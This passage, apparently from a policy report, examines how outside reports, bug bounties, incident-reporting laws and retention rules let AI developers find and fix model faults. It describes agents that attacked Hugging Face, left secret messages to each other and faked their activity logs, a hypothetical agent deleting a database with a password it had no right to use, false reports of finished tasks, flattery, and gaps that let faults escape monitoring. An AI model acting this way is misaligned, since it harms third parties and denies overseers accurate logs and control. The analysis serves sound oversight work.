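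Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that Google created a separate reward programme for AI in 2025. Its programme for abuse reports had previously covered AI. Google's first dedicated AI event, held in Tokyo that April, produced more than 70 reports and more than $400,000 in rewards, or very roughly $5,700 per report. Across all its products, Google paid a record total of over $17 million in rewards that year. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reports that rewards depend on the product as well as the fault, with lower rewards for attacks on minor products.

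| Programme | What earns a reward | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, invitation-only round, 2025 | A universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers | $25,000 |
| OpenAI biology bounty, April to June 2026 | One prompt that gets answers to five questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI safety bounty, since March 2026 | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of company secrets, ways to evade account bans | $7,500 at launch |
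| Google AI programme, since 2025 | Attacks on AI products, including theft of users' data | $20,000 |

The companies publish prizes and participant numbers more readily than how long they took to fix the problems people found. SecureBio's dates are a useful exception, but they come from a test before release, when OpenAI could change the model without disrupting customers.

### Why tendencies rarely earn a bounty

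In 2023 OpenAI excluded model safety issues from its bug bounty. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes OpenAI's explanation that such issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI's 2026 safety bounty accepts more, but its rules still reflect that reasoning. For faults outside the listed categories, OpenAI will consider a reward if the report shows a direct path to user harm and includes discrete steps to fix the problem.

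A jailbreak is easy to judge by such rules. The organiser chooses the questions in advance, and the tester submits a prompt. Staff can run it to see whether it works, and they can tell who submitted it first. The developer can often respond by retraining a classifier.

A claim that a model flatters people too much is much harder to judge. One reply proves little because even a good model will sometimes praise a weak plan, so the tester has to show how often this happens. If flattery rose from 5% to 8% of replies after an update, a tester would need over 1,000 replies from each version to detect the change with the same error allowances as in Kaplan's drift test. The developer may already have withdrawn the older version. The tester and developer would also have to agree on what counts as flattery. Even then, the tester's prompts might not resemble what users ask, so the developer would need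 to check real traffic to find out how much the finding mattered.

To qualify for OpenAI's safety bounty, an attack that hijacks an agent must work at least 50% of the time. The threshold is reasonable for attacks because it screens out flukes that staff couldn't reproduce. But a similar requirement would exclude any fault that occurs once in 100,000 responses, however serious.

Some tendencies also develop slowly. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations of 15 to more than 200 exchanges in which users handed Claude one personal decision after another. A paid tester could imitate such a user, but that wouldn't show how often real users do this or whether they later regret it.

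SecureBio's work suggests a partial solution. Rarely refusing a type of request is a tendency, and SecureBio could demonstrate it by counting refusals across a fixed set of requests. A bounty could work the same way. The tester would submit a set of prompts, rules for grading the replies and a measured rate, and the developer would pay if it found a similar rate on its own traffic. Such a report would take far more work to check than a jailbreak, and the reward would also have to be large enough to cover the tester's work.

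Software bounty programmes are moving towards shorter reports. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* explains that Google now wants little more than a way to reproduce the bug, because AI has made long write-ups effortless. If AI safety programmes follow, testers with statistical evidence about a model's behaviour may find it even harder to get their reports considered.

### Standard reports and legal protection

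Researchers working outside a bug bounty may not know whom to tell about a flaw, what to include in a report or whether the developer will penalise them for looking. To address these problems, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard flaw reports, legal protection for people who test in good faith, and coordination among developers whose models share a flaw.

A dispute over Claude Fable 5 shows the need for standard reports. A researcher claimed to have jailbroken the model, but Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, writes that Anthropic examined the examples and found some had not come from Fable 5. This may be because Anthropic's system passes flagged requests to a weaker model. A report with the full transcript and the model behind each reply could have settled the dispute quickly.

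Anthropic also judged that the real Fable 5 outputs contained only general information that was already public. A standard form can't settle that kind of disagreement. Anthropic was assessing its own product, so an independent expert's judgment would be more convincing.

Under a legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue testers or close their accounts if they follow certain rules. Testers need this protection because their work can look like misuse. Someone who sends forty dangerous questions to test a classifier leaves the same record as someone who wants the answers, and developers ban accounts on that kind of evidence.

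The main objection to protecting testers is that abusers could claim to be testers once a developer noticed them. Developers could reduce this risk by requiring testers to register first, but could then turn away critics they disliked. A better rule might be to protect anyone who reports a finding promptly and doesn't use it to cause harm, though the developer would still have to investigate some false claims.

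Bounties provide limited protection of this kind, since participants have permission to attack the product within the programme's rules. The programmes in the table probably wouldn't cover a researcher comparing flattery in four companies' chatbots. One company also can't give permission on behalf of another. OpenAI's safety bounty allows some tests of how its agents connect to outside tools, but testers must also obey the terms of the companies that run those tools.

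### Flaws that several models share

Coordination between developers matters because a jailbreak that works on one model may work on others, and abusers already move between companies. Secrecy rules can hinder this coordination. If someone in OpenAI's biology bounty found a universal jailbreak that also worked on Claude or Gemini, the agreement would apparently prevent them from warning Anthropic or Google without OpenAI's consent. OpenAI could pass on the warning itself, as it did with its tip about an influence operation. A bounty agreement could require the developer to do so without making the jailbreak public.

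Developers have adopted parts of Longpre and co-authors' proposals, though not necessarily because of their paper. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have written rules for certain kinds of report. Anthropic is also working on something closer to a common standard, after a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted the US government to impose export controls. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic concluded the industry had no consistent way to evaluate and respond to jailbreaks.

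Anthropic published an early draft of a jailbreak severity scale when it made Fable 5 available again in July. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many areas it affects, how easily someone could use it for harm and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic also said it would start a HackerOne programme for reporting possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of the model.

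A shared scale could help companies decide which warnings to send each other. But it measures only what an attacker gains, so it can't be used to rate a model that flatters users or a coding agent that falsely reports that it finished a task. Developers would need a separate scale for such faults, based on how often they occur and how much they harm ordinary users.

Independent contests may help developers find flaws that their models share. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports on a contest with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading AI companies. An organiser who receives attacks on several models can test each attack on all of them, which a single developer's bounty isn't set up to do.

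### From an outside report to a confirmed repair

The three channels support different stages of the correction cycle.

| Stage | Ratings and complaints | Bounties | Research reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Common faults that users notice and dislike | Weaknesses in safeguards | Tendencies that take a planned test to reveal |
| Measurement | Unreliable, because users choose whether to rate | No rate for ordinary use | A rate on the researcher's test, which may differ from live use |
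| Diagnosis | A complaint may identify the reply at fault | A working attack to study | Controlled comparisons that can narrow down the cause |
| Repair | Examples for training, if staff check them first | Examples for retraining a classifier | Test cases and sometimes a proposed fix |
| Verification | Weak, because the raters may change | Good for the reported attack | Good if the developer repeats the same test |

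A fix that blocks most attempts at a reported attack still leaves some risk. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the new classifier blocks the technique behind the export controls in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts still succeeded, and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. The failed attempts would give Anthropic plenty of reason to ban the account, so combining the classifier with account bans offers more protection than the classifier alone. But the 99% figure applies only to the technique Anthropic already knew about. The company needs new testers to attack the repaired system to find out whether a variation still works.

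## Incident reporting to governments and public databases

An incident report describes harm that an AI system has caused or nearly caused. Unlike ratings, bounties and research reports, which inform a developer about faults in its own models, it goes to somebody outside the company, usually a government office. Volunteers and international bodies also compile public databases of incidents.

Incident reports can contain two things that a developer's logs lack. The first is the harm itself, which often happens on somebody else's computers or after the conversation has ended. When an agent breaks into another company, its logs show the commands it ran, but not what the company lost or whether it noticed the break-in. For example, KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion on its own before OpenAI knew of its models' role.

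The second is a comparison across companies. Suppose the models of three developers share a fault that causes one serious case per company in an average year, and that staff dismiss a single case as a fluke but investigate two. If the cases occur at random and λ is the expected number, the chance of seeing at least two is

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ)

For one company (λ = 1), the chance is about 26%. An office that received reports from all three (λ = 3) would have an 80% chance. If the companies reported only half of their cases, the chance would fall to 44%, so the value of pooling depends heavily on what the companies are required to report.

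### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for two groups. One is providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. The other is providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Both must report a "serious incident", meaning an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

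- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The American state laws use a narrower term. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a "critical safety incident" as one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
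- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies this definition almost word for word but sets a shorter deadline.

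| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's provider | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No publication required |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Serious incidents | At most 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches | The national market surveillance authority | No publication required |
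| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |

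If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

Only some of these rules apply so far. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the amendments did not defer these duties, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

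High-risk systems got more time to comply with the EU's AI Act, but the delay does not clearly cover incident reporting. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the main requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027. The amended timetable, reproduced in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, delays only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. The reporting duty is in a later chapter, so it formally began on 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists it as applicable since then to AI in certain regulated products. But the delayed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and it is hard to see how a provider could owe a report before those rules apply.

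New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Legislature. It replaces a version passed in 2025, which lawmakers repealed. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes a similar law passed in Illinois.

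#### The EU code of practice

"Without undue delay" is vague, so the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI puts numbers on it. The code is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Its deadlines run from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Result | First report due within |
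|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

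The EU also asks for much more detail than California. California's form has four items, which can support detection but little else: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A report under the EU code covers the chain of events, an analysis of the root cause, what the developer has done in response, and any related patterns from its monitoring, including near misses. Such a report could help another developer diagnose the same fault if the AI Office shared the findings.

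### One damaged database under each rule

Suppose a small German company asks a coding agent, built on a widely released model, to speed up its web shop. On 1 December 2026 the agent finds a password for the hosting provider's main database, logs in and deletes tables to free up space. Three hundred other businesses lose their orders, at a total cost of $2 million, but nobody is hurt. The hosting provider's complaint reaches the model's developer on 8 December. On 10 December the developer's staff find the transcript and confirm what happened.

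In the EU, the developer probably has to report. The agent used a password it had no right to use and destroyed data, which looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, so the code gives the developer five days to report. If the complaint was specific enough to make the developer aware of its model's involvement, the report is due by 13 December. If the developer learned of that involvement only from the transcript, the deadline is 15 December. The developer could argue that this was only damage to property, which would give it until 23 or 25 December. The separate duty for high-risk systems doesn't apply, because a general coding agent is not normally classed as high-risk.

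In California, the same developer almost certainly has nothing to report. Nobody was injured, the loss is 0.2% of the $1 billion threshold, and the agent did not deceive its developer. If one of the 300 businesses had been a clinic and a patient had been harmed, the incident might qualify as a loss of control causing injury, and the report would be due by 25 December. The developer could still dispute this, since SB 53 does not define "loss of control". The outcome would be the same under New York's law, but from January the developer would have only 72 hours to report.

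All of these deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so they start earlier for a developer that monitors its agents well and may never start for one that doesn't read the transcripts. If the January 2026 incident that Anthropic overlooked until August had been reportable under these rules, the deadline would have run from August. New York's wording is somewhat stricter, because the deadline also starts once a developer has learned enough facts to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The rule therefore applies to a company that has the facts but avoids the obvious conclusion, though it still doesn't reach a company that hasn't looked at the evidence.

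### A fault that has no date

Suppose the same model slowly gets worse at respecting such boundaries. In January its agents use passwords they shouldn't in 10 sessions per 100,000, and the rate rises by a fifth every month. After four months it has doubled, but no single day stands out as the day of the incident.

SB 53 would not require an incident report at any point. Its damage threshold applies to each incident separately, so a thousand losses of $2 million each would not meet it, even though they total $2 billion. The law does require large developers to send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A worsening trend could appear in these summaries, but only if the developer saw it in its own use and thought it was relevant to catastrophic risk.

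The EU's rules come closer to covering gradual faults. The Act includes harm that a malfunction causes indirectly, so developers must report a gradual fault once it has seriously harmed someone and they recognise the link. The report would then describe the earlier pattern of near misses. The code also requires developers to revise the risk report they give the AI Office when they have reason to doubt its conclusions, but only for systemic risks. Increasing flattery, for instance, would probably not have to be reported until it had contributed to something like a serious mental health crisis.

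Regulators will therefore learn about value drift mostly after it has caused harm, if at all. A better rule for this kind of fault would require developers to report measured rates at fixed intervals, using the same grader each time.

### The Hugging Face breach and California's threshold

The incident at Hugging Face tested the American definition within months of its taking effect. Legal researchers Arnold and Llerena conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. Three of the definition's four categories require injury or enormous damage, which left only deception, and that category applies only if three conditions all hold.

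Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the first condition, deceptive techniques against the developer, was met, because public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide their efforts. They judged the second arguably met, since OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking on a set task, not an attack on a real company. The third, materially increased catastrophic risk, seemed the hardest to satisfy because the financial harm was limited and no one was injured.

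California agreed that the law didn't apply. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later added that SB 53 isn't meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

In late August, after the hearing, an investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 700 of them had joined the attack. Faking a log is about as clear a case of deceiving the developer as one could expect, so the case that the first condition was met now looks much stronger. The third condition may still not be met, but an attack that hundreds of agents carried out without instructions is at least some evidence of increased risk. These findings make California's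 August answer harder to defend, though it was reasonable given what was public at the time.

This supports Arnold and Llerena's main criticism. Under the law, a developer need not report until it has established that a model deceived it and that catastrophic risk has risen, although the purpose of reporting is to find such things out. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report unexpected behaviour, signs of dangerous abilities and security failures even when no harm has followed.

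Two objections to a wide reporting duty are that it would be costly and that it penalises the companies that look hardest for problems. Arnold and Llerena answer that the required reports are so short that a wider duty would cost little, and that less urgent incidents could wait for periodic reports. They also suggest letting companies submit anonymous or combined reports, which reduces that penalty but would make companies harder to compare.

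#### Filings so far

The public doesn't know whether any developer has filed a report under SB 53. Developers submit reports through a confidential portal run by Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, and the law exempts the reports from public records requests. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

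The first official information should come in 2027. From 1 January that year, the law requires the office to produce an annual anonymised summary (Counsel Stack reproduces the reporting section in full). A summary with no incidents would be hard to interpret, because even the most widely discussed AI incident of 2026 would not appear in it.

OpenAI voluntarily published its account of the breach the day after it realised that its own models were responsible, sooner than any of the deadlines above would have required. But a company that reports voluntarily can choose what to cover. OpenAI gave the outside investigators access only to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although its staff had noticed irregular activity in May, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. They left out the questions that matter most for judging whether a developer can correct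 its models, such as how long detection took and whether earlier warnings were not acted on.

Several of those involved now want a stronger law. OpenAI is among them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent testing and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These are proposals, and SB 53 has not changed.

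### The 2026 inquiries

Since the reporting laws produced little, regulators have used their powers to demand information. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the OpenAI breach. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the FTC sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

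The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it doesn't need to show that either company broke a reporting rule. A subpoena can also reveal internal messages and decisions that no incident form covers. But it comes months after the incident and concerns companies already under suspicion, so it can't replace routine reports.

The European Commission has gone furthest in using AI law itself. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

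On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson who would say only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. A company that breaks the Act's rules can be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

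#### Whether the AI Act covers research tests

The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and the 2026 incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the law covers models that escape a test environment. Some lawyers say it does not.

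People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act gives this argument some support, because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", but this is of limited help to the Commission because the phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, and nobody planned for these agents to reach the internet.

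Whether the exemption applies probably depends largely on which model was involved. If the developer had released the model before the test, the exemption hardly fits, and the Commission can argue that the duties for that model applied in full. For a research model that never reached the market, the companies have the better argument. Exempting such models would be awkward, because developers often use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products.

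### The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor

Public databases have no legal threshold, so they include many events that the statutes leave out. A non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which started in 2020. Anyone can submit a link to a published account of harm involving AI. Editors then decide whether the account describes a new incident or adds to an existing entry. The database passed 1,000 incidents in 2025.

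The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. Language models pick out the articles about AI incidents and group those that describe the same event. The OECD also counts hazards, events that could plausibly have led to harm, and its definition of an incident includes a series of events. In principle, a slowly worsening fault could therefore qualify.

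In practice, both databases rely mainly on press reports, so a fault has to make the news before they record it. No single case of calculator hacking, for example, would interest a journalist, and neither database could have included Anthropic's January incident before August.

Because the databases rely on press reports, their totals are also a poor measure of how much harm AI does. If journalists write up 2% of incidents one year and 4% the next, the count doubles even if the number of incidents stays the same. The databases also don't record how much people use each model, and developers rarely publish those figures, so ten incidents with one company's model and five with another's don't show that the first is worse. A developer can't use the count to check whether a fix worked either, since reports about an old version may appear months after the company has replaced it.

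Public databases are more useful for detection, and the EU code expects developers to look through media reports and incident databases for harm involving their own models. Journalists sometimes find incidents that companies have not disclosed. Reuters, for example, linked OpenAI to a May 2026 incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website.

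## What share of use can be observed

Journalists sometimes learn of a fault before the developer does, partly because developers can't see all the use of their own models. Coverage is the share of a model's use that a given monitoring method can examine. A usage classifier can score messages as they are sent without storing anything, but a Clio analysis, a deployment simulation or a human investigation needs a stored transcript. Whether one exists depends on how the customer accesses the model.

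### Seven routes to a model

The table lists the usual storage periods for conversations that no safety system has flagged. The periods come from the companies' help pages and terms, mainly Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. "Mythos-class" is Anthropic's name for its most capable models, which include Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

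| Route | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years without identifying details if the user allows training | Until the user deletes it, then usually up to 30 days | 18 months by default; up to 3 years for chats that reviewers have read |
| Temporary chat | Never used to improve models; up to 30 days in business accounts | Up to 30 days | 72 hours |
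| Business accounts | Until the customer deletes it, then up to 30 days | The customer's workspace policy decides | The customer's administrator decides; 72 hours with history off |
| Developer interface | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | 55 days |
| Zero-retention contract | Nothing for most models; 30 days for Mythos-class models, with exceptions | Nothing, except images flagged as possible child abuse | Nothing, if the customer avoids features that store data |
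| Third-party clouds | 30 days for Mythos-class models | Up to 30 days for the main models on Google Cloud, in Google's storage | On its own cloud, suspicious prompts for up to 90 days |
| Downloadable weights | – | Nothing | Nothing |

Staff may not be allowed to read what their company stores. In the Gemini app, trained reviewers, some of them contractors, read a subset of chats and judge whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful. Their reviews can reveal model faults that no classifier covers. Reviewers may also see temporary chats, but only for protective purposes such as investigating abuse.

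On the developer interface, human review usually starts when content is flagged. Google's *Abuse monitoring* allows authorised employees to assess flagged prompts and outputs. For Mythos-class models, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that, by default, no staff can read retained business conversations. A few approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log records each access.

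Flags also affect how long developers keep a transcript. If Anthropic's systems flag a conversation as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic keeps the conversation for up to two years and its classifier scores for up to seven. This helps with misuse, but if a model falsely claims to have tested a program, the user has broken no rule, so Anthropic deletes the transcript on the ordinary schedule.

Google's cloud rules favour misuse detection even more strongly. For nearly all of its own models, Google logs prompts only after a classifier has detected something suspicious, and it doesn't log responses, so the logs can't show what the model did wrong. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a separate contract from the standard online terms, are exempt from this logging by default.

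Third-party clouds add another company between the model and its developer. According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google stores the prompts and responses when customers use OpenAI's main models through Google Cloud, but OpenAI decides who gets zero retention. This is a clear example of logging across distributed infrastructure, which Rao and colleagues list among the challenges of monitoring.

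Published analyses cover less than the developers store. The original Clio study left out business customers. In their main simulation of ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the developer interface, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. They also used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Their 1.3 million conversations therefore represent only part of the use described in the table's first row, and they caution that their rates best represent that part.

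Developers rarely publish how their traffic divides among the routes, so outsiders can't turn the table into a percentage.

### Zero retention and its replacements

Under a zero-retention contract, the developer doesn't keep prompts or responses after processing a request. Its classifiers still run, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that they evaluate each interaction separately. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an OpenAI manager's example of what this can miss: someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect.

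In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days of data retention for its Mythos-class models, even from customers with zero-retention contracts. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 as a result, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation also declined to run its verified tests on the model, because doing so would have exposed its private test questions. The rule let Anthropic see more of how its remaining customers used the models, but it lost an outside evaluation.

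Both companies have since designed a compromise in which conversations stay in storage the customer controls and automated systems look for patterns across them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) lists the main targets as signs of stolen passwords and serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the public beta opened on 23 November. The customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

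*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that the system can catch agents that go beyond what their users intended. The alerts contain no prompts or responses, and neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations. In OpenAI's version, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer shares more.

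This should help developers detect faults on a route where they previously saw very little, but it helps them little with the rest of the correction cycle. Suppose an alert shows that an agent broke into a customer's internal database without being told to. The customer can change the passwords, but only Anthropic can retrain Claude. Anthropic depends on the customer's reports to diagnose the fault, and it has promised not to train models or classifiers on the stored data. The arrangement suits misuse much better. If someone is using a stolen key, the customer can cancel it without any change to the model.

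In its article, DeepLearning.AI objects that the developer's software still has to read the data, and that neither company had published an independent audit. OpenAI has since published a technical paper on its system, but a company's own description is weaker evidence than an audit. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer to investigate severe risks, but it gives written notice first, which would warn a customer who was abusing the model.

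### The wait for a first flag

A simple model shows how coverage affects detection. Let c be the coverage, s the share of covered traffic that the developer samples and r the recall of its grader. If every occurrence of a fault has the same chance of being covered, sampled and recognised, independently of the others, the mean number of occurrences up to and including the first flag is

1 / (c × s × r)

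With a coverage of 0.6, a 1% sample and a recall of 0.8, the developer would get its first true flag after a fault had occurred about 208 times on average. For a fault that occurs five times a day, that is an average wait of 42 days. Half of the time the wait would be under 29 days, but one time in twenty it would be over four months.

| Coverage | Sample | Recall | Occurrences up to the first flag | Days at five a day |
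|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1% | 0.8 | 208 | 42 |
| 0.6 | 1% | 1.0 | 167 | 33 |
| 1.0 | 1% | 0.8 | 125 | 25 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 0.8 | 21 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 1% | 0.8 | 2,500 | 500 |
| 0.6 | 1% | 0.01 | 16,667 | 3,333 |

A larger sample shortens the wait most, though grading ten times as many responses costs about ten times as much. A perfect grader saves only nine days here. But if the grader catches almost no faults of a certain kind, the developer will effectively never get a flag for them, even if it grades every response.

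The independence assumption often fails. A developer may cover 60% of all traffic but only 5% of the sessions in which a particular fault occurs. For example, a fault that appears only in long coding tasks would occur mostly on the routes that Williams and colleagues left out of their main study. At 5% coverage, the fifth row of the table applies, and the average wait is 500 days instead of 42.

Average recall can mislead in the same way. A grader with an average recall of 0.8 might catch 80% of every form of a fault, or it might catch four of five forms every time and never flag the fifth. Sampling accounts instead of conversations causes a similar problem when one account produces every case. A developer that follows a fixed 1% of accounts then has a 99% chance of seeing none of the cases, however long it waits.

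The first flag may come after the developer has started deleting the relevant transcripts. In the first example, there is a 49% chance that no flag will come in the first 30 days. A developer that deletes transcripts after 30 days would by then be losing the earliest cases, which could have shown whether the fault began with a particular update. Anthropic was able to find its January test incident in August because it had kept the transcript of its own test. It would normally have deleted an unflagged customer session on its developer interface from the same time by the end of February.

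One flag is enough to detect a fault, but measuring how often it occurs takes many more. With 100 true flags, the 95% range would extend about 20% either side of the estimated rate. At the rates in the first row, collecting that many would take over 11 years. A developer who has found one case would do better to write a grader for that fault and run it on every transcript it still has.

### Downloadable weights

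OpenAI and Google have released some models, such as gpt-oss-safeguard and Gemma 3, as weights that anyone can download. When people run these models on their own machines, the developer receives no transcripts or classifier scores, so it can't observe any of that use. It can't ban an account either. If it publishes a corrected version, the old copies continue to work. Users can also retrain the weights without telling the developer, as Kaplan did.

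Open weights have one advantage for monitoring. Outside researchers can test a downloaded model as often as they like, inspect its internal states and replay public conversations through it, and the model will not change between tests. They can find faults in the original weights and estimate how often their own prompts trigger them, but not how often those faults occur in private use or how modified copies behave.

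### Drift in every copy and in one assistant

Value drift is much easier to notice if all copies of a model share it. Suppose an update adds one flattering reply per 1,000 conversations on a service with ten million conversations a day, or 10,000 extra flattering replies daily. With the coverage, sample and recall of the first example, the developer would get about 48 extra flags a day. If the usual number of flags is fairly steady, staff should notice the change within days.

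An assistant can also change for one user while the model's weights stay the same, because it draws on stored information about that person. OpenAI lists saved memories, a memory summary, past chats, files and connected apps among the places where ChatGPT may hold such information. If a user often rewards agreement, the assistant might store notes that lead it to agree more, and later conversations could add more such notes.

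Suppose such an assistant has 20 conversations a day and its behaviour has shifted slightly in all of them. Each reply looks acceptable alone, so a grader might recognise the shift only 5% of the time. With a coverage of 0.6 and a 1% sample, the first flag would come after about 3,300 conversations, or 167 days, and staff would probably dismiss it as an isolated bad reply. Aggregate analysis would not help much, because minimum cluster sizes exclude patterns found in only a few accounts. Anthropic also states that the research version of Clio never analyses a specific individual's behaviour, which protects privacy but prevents analysts from using this version to follow one assistant over time.

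Drift might not show up in an average, even if it affected millions of assistants. If half of them became more flattering and half became blunter, the overall rate of flattery might not change. To detect this, a developer would have to measure how much assistants differ from one another and whether those differences are growing.

Some recent evidence shows that behaviour can change during use without retraining. The long-running model that OpenAI described in July 2026 retained its instructions less well as sessions grew longer. Pogorelec mentions a case from Anthropic's September threat report, an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which an agent kept stolen passwords between sessions, which affected what it could do later. However, the attack was misuse and OpenAI's finding concerned single sessions, so neither shows that a personal assistant's values drift over months. Researchers would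 have to follow the same accounts for months to establish that.

ChatGPT already has a feature that could make such a study easier. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes a personalised mode that can use existing memories, custom instructions and plugins, and an unpersonalised mode that uses none of them. Neither mode creates new memories. A researcher could therefore put the same questions to one person's assistant in both modes every month:

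effect of stored information = rate when personalised − rate when unpersonalised

If the gap grows over the year, the stored information is the likely cause, since a model update would normally affect both modes. Some of the gap would be harmless, because people want answers tailored to them. The user would need to leave custom instructions and plugins unchanged, and the researcher would need the user's permission and enough questions to separate a real change from random variation.

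To correct this kind of drift, the user would have to delete the memories, because going back to an earlier model would leave them in place. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory created from it.

### A model that behaves well when watched

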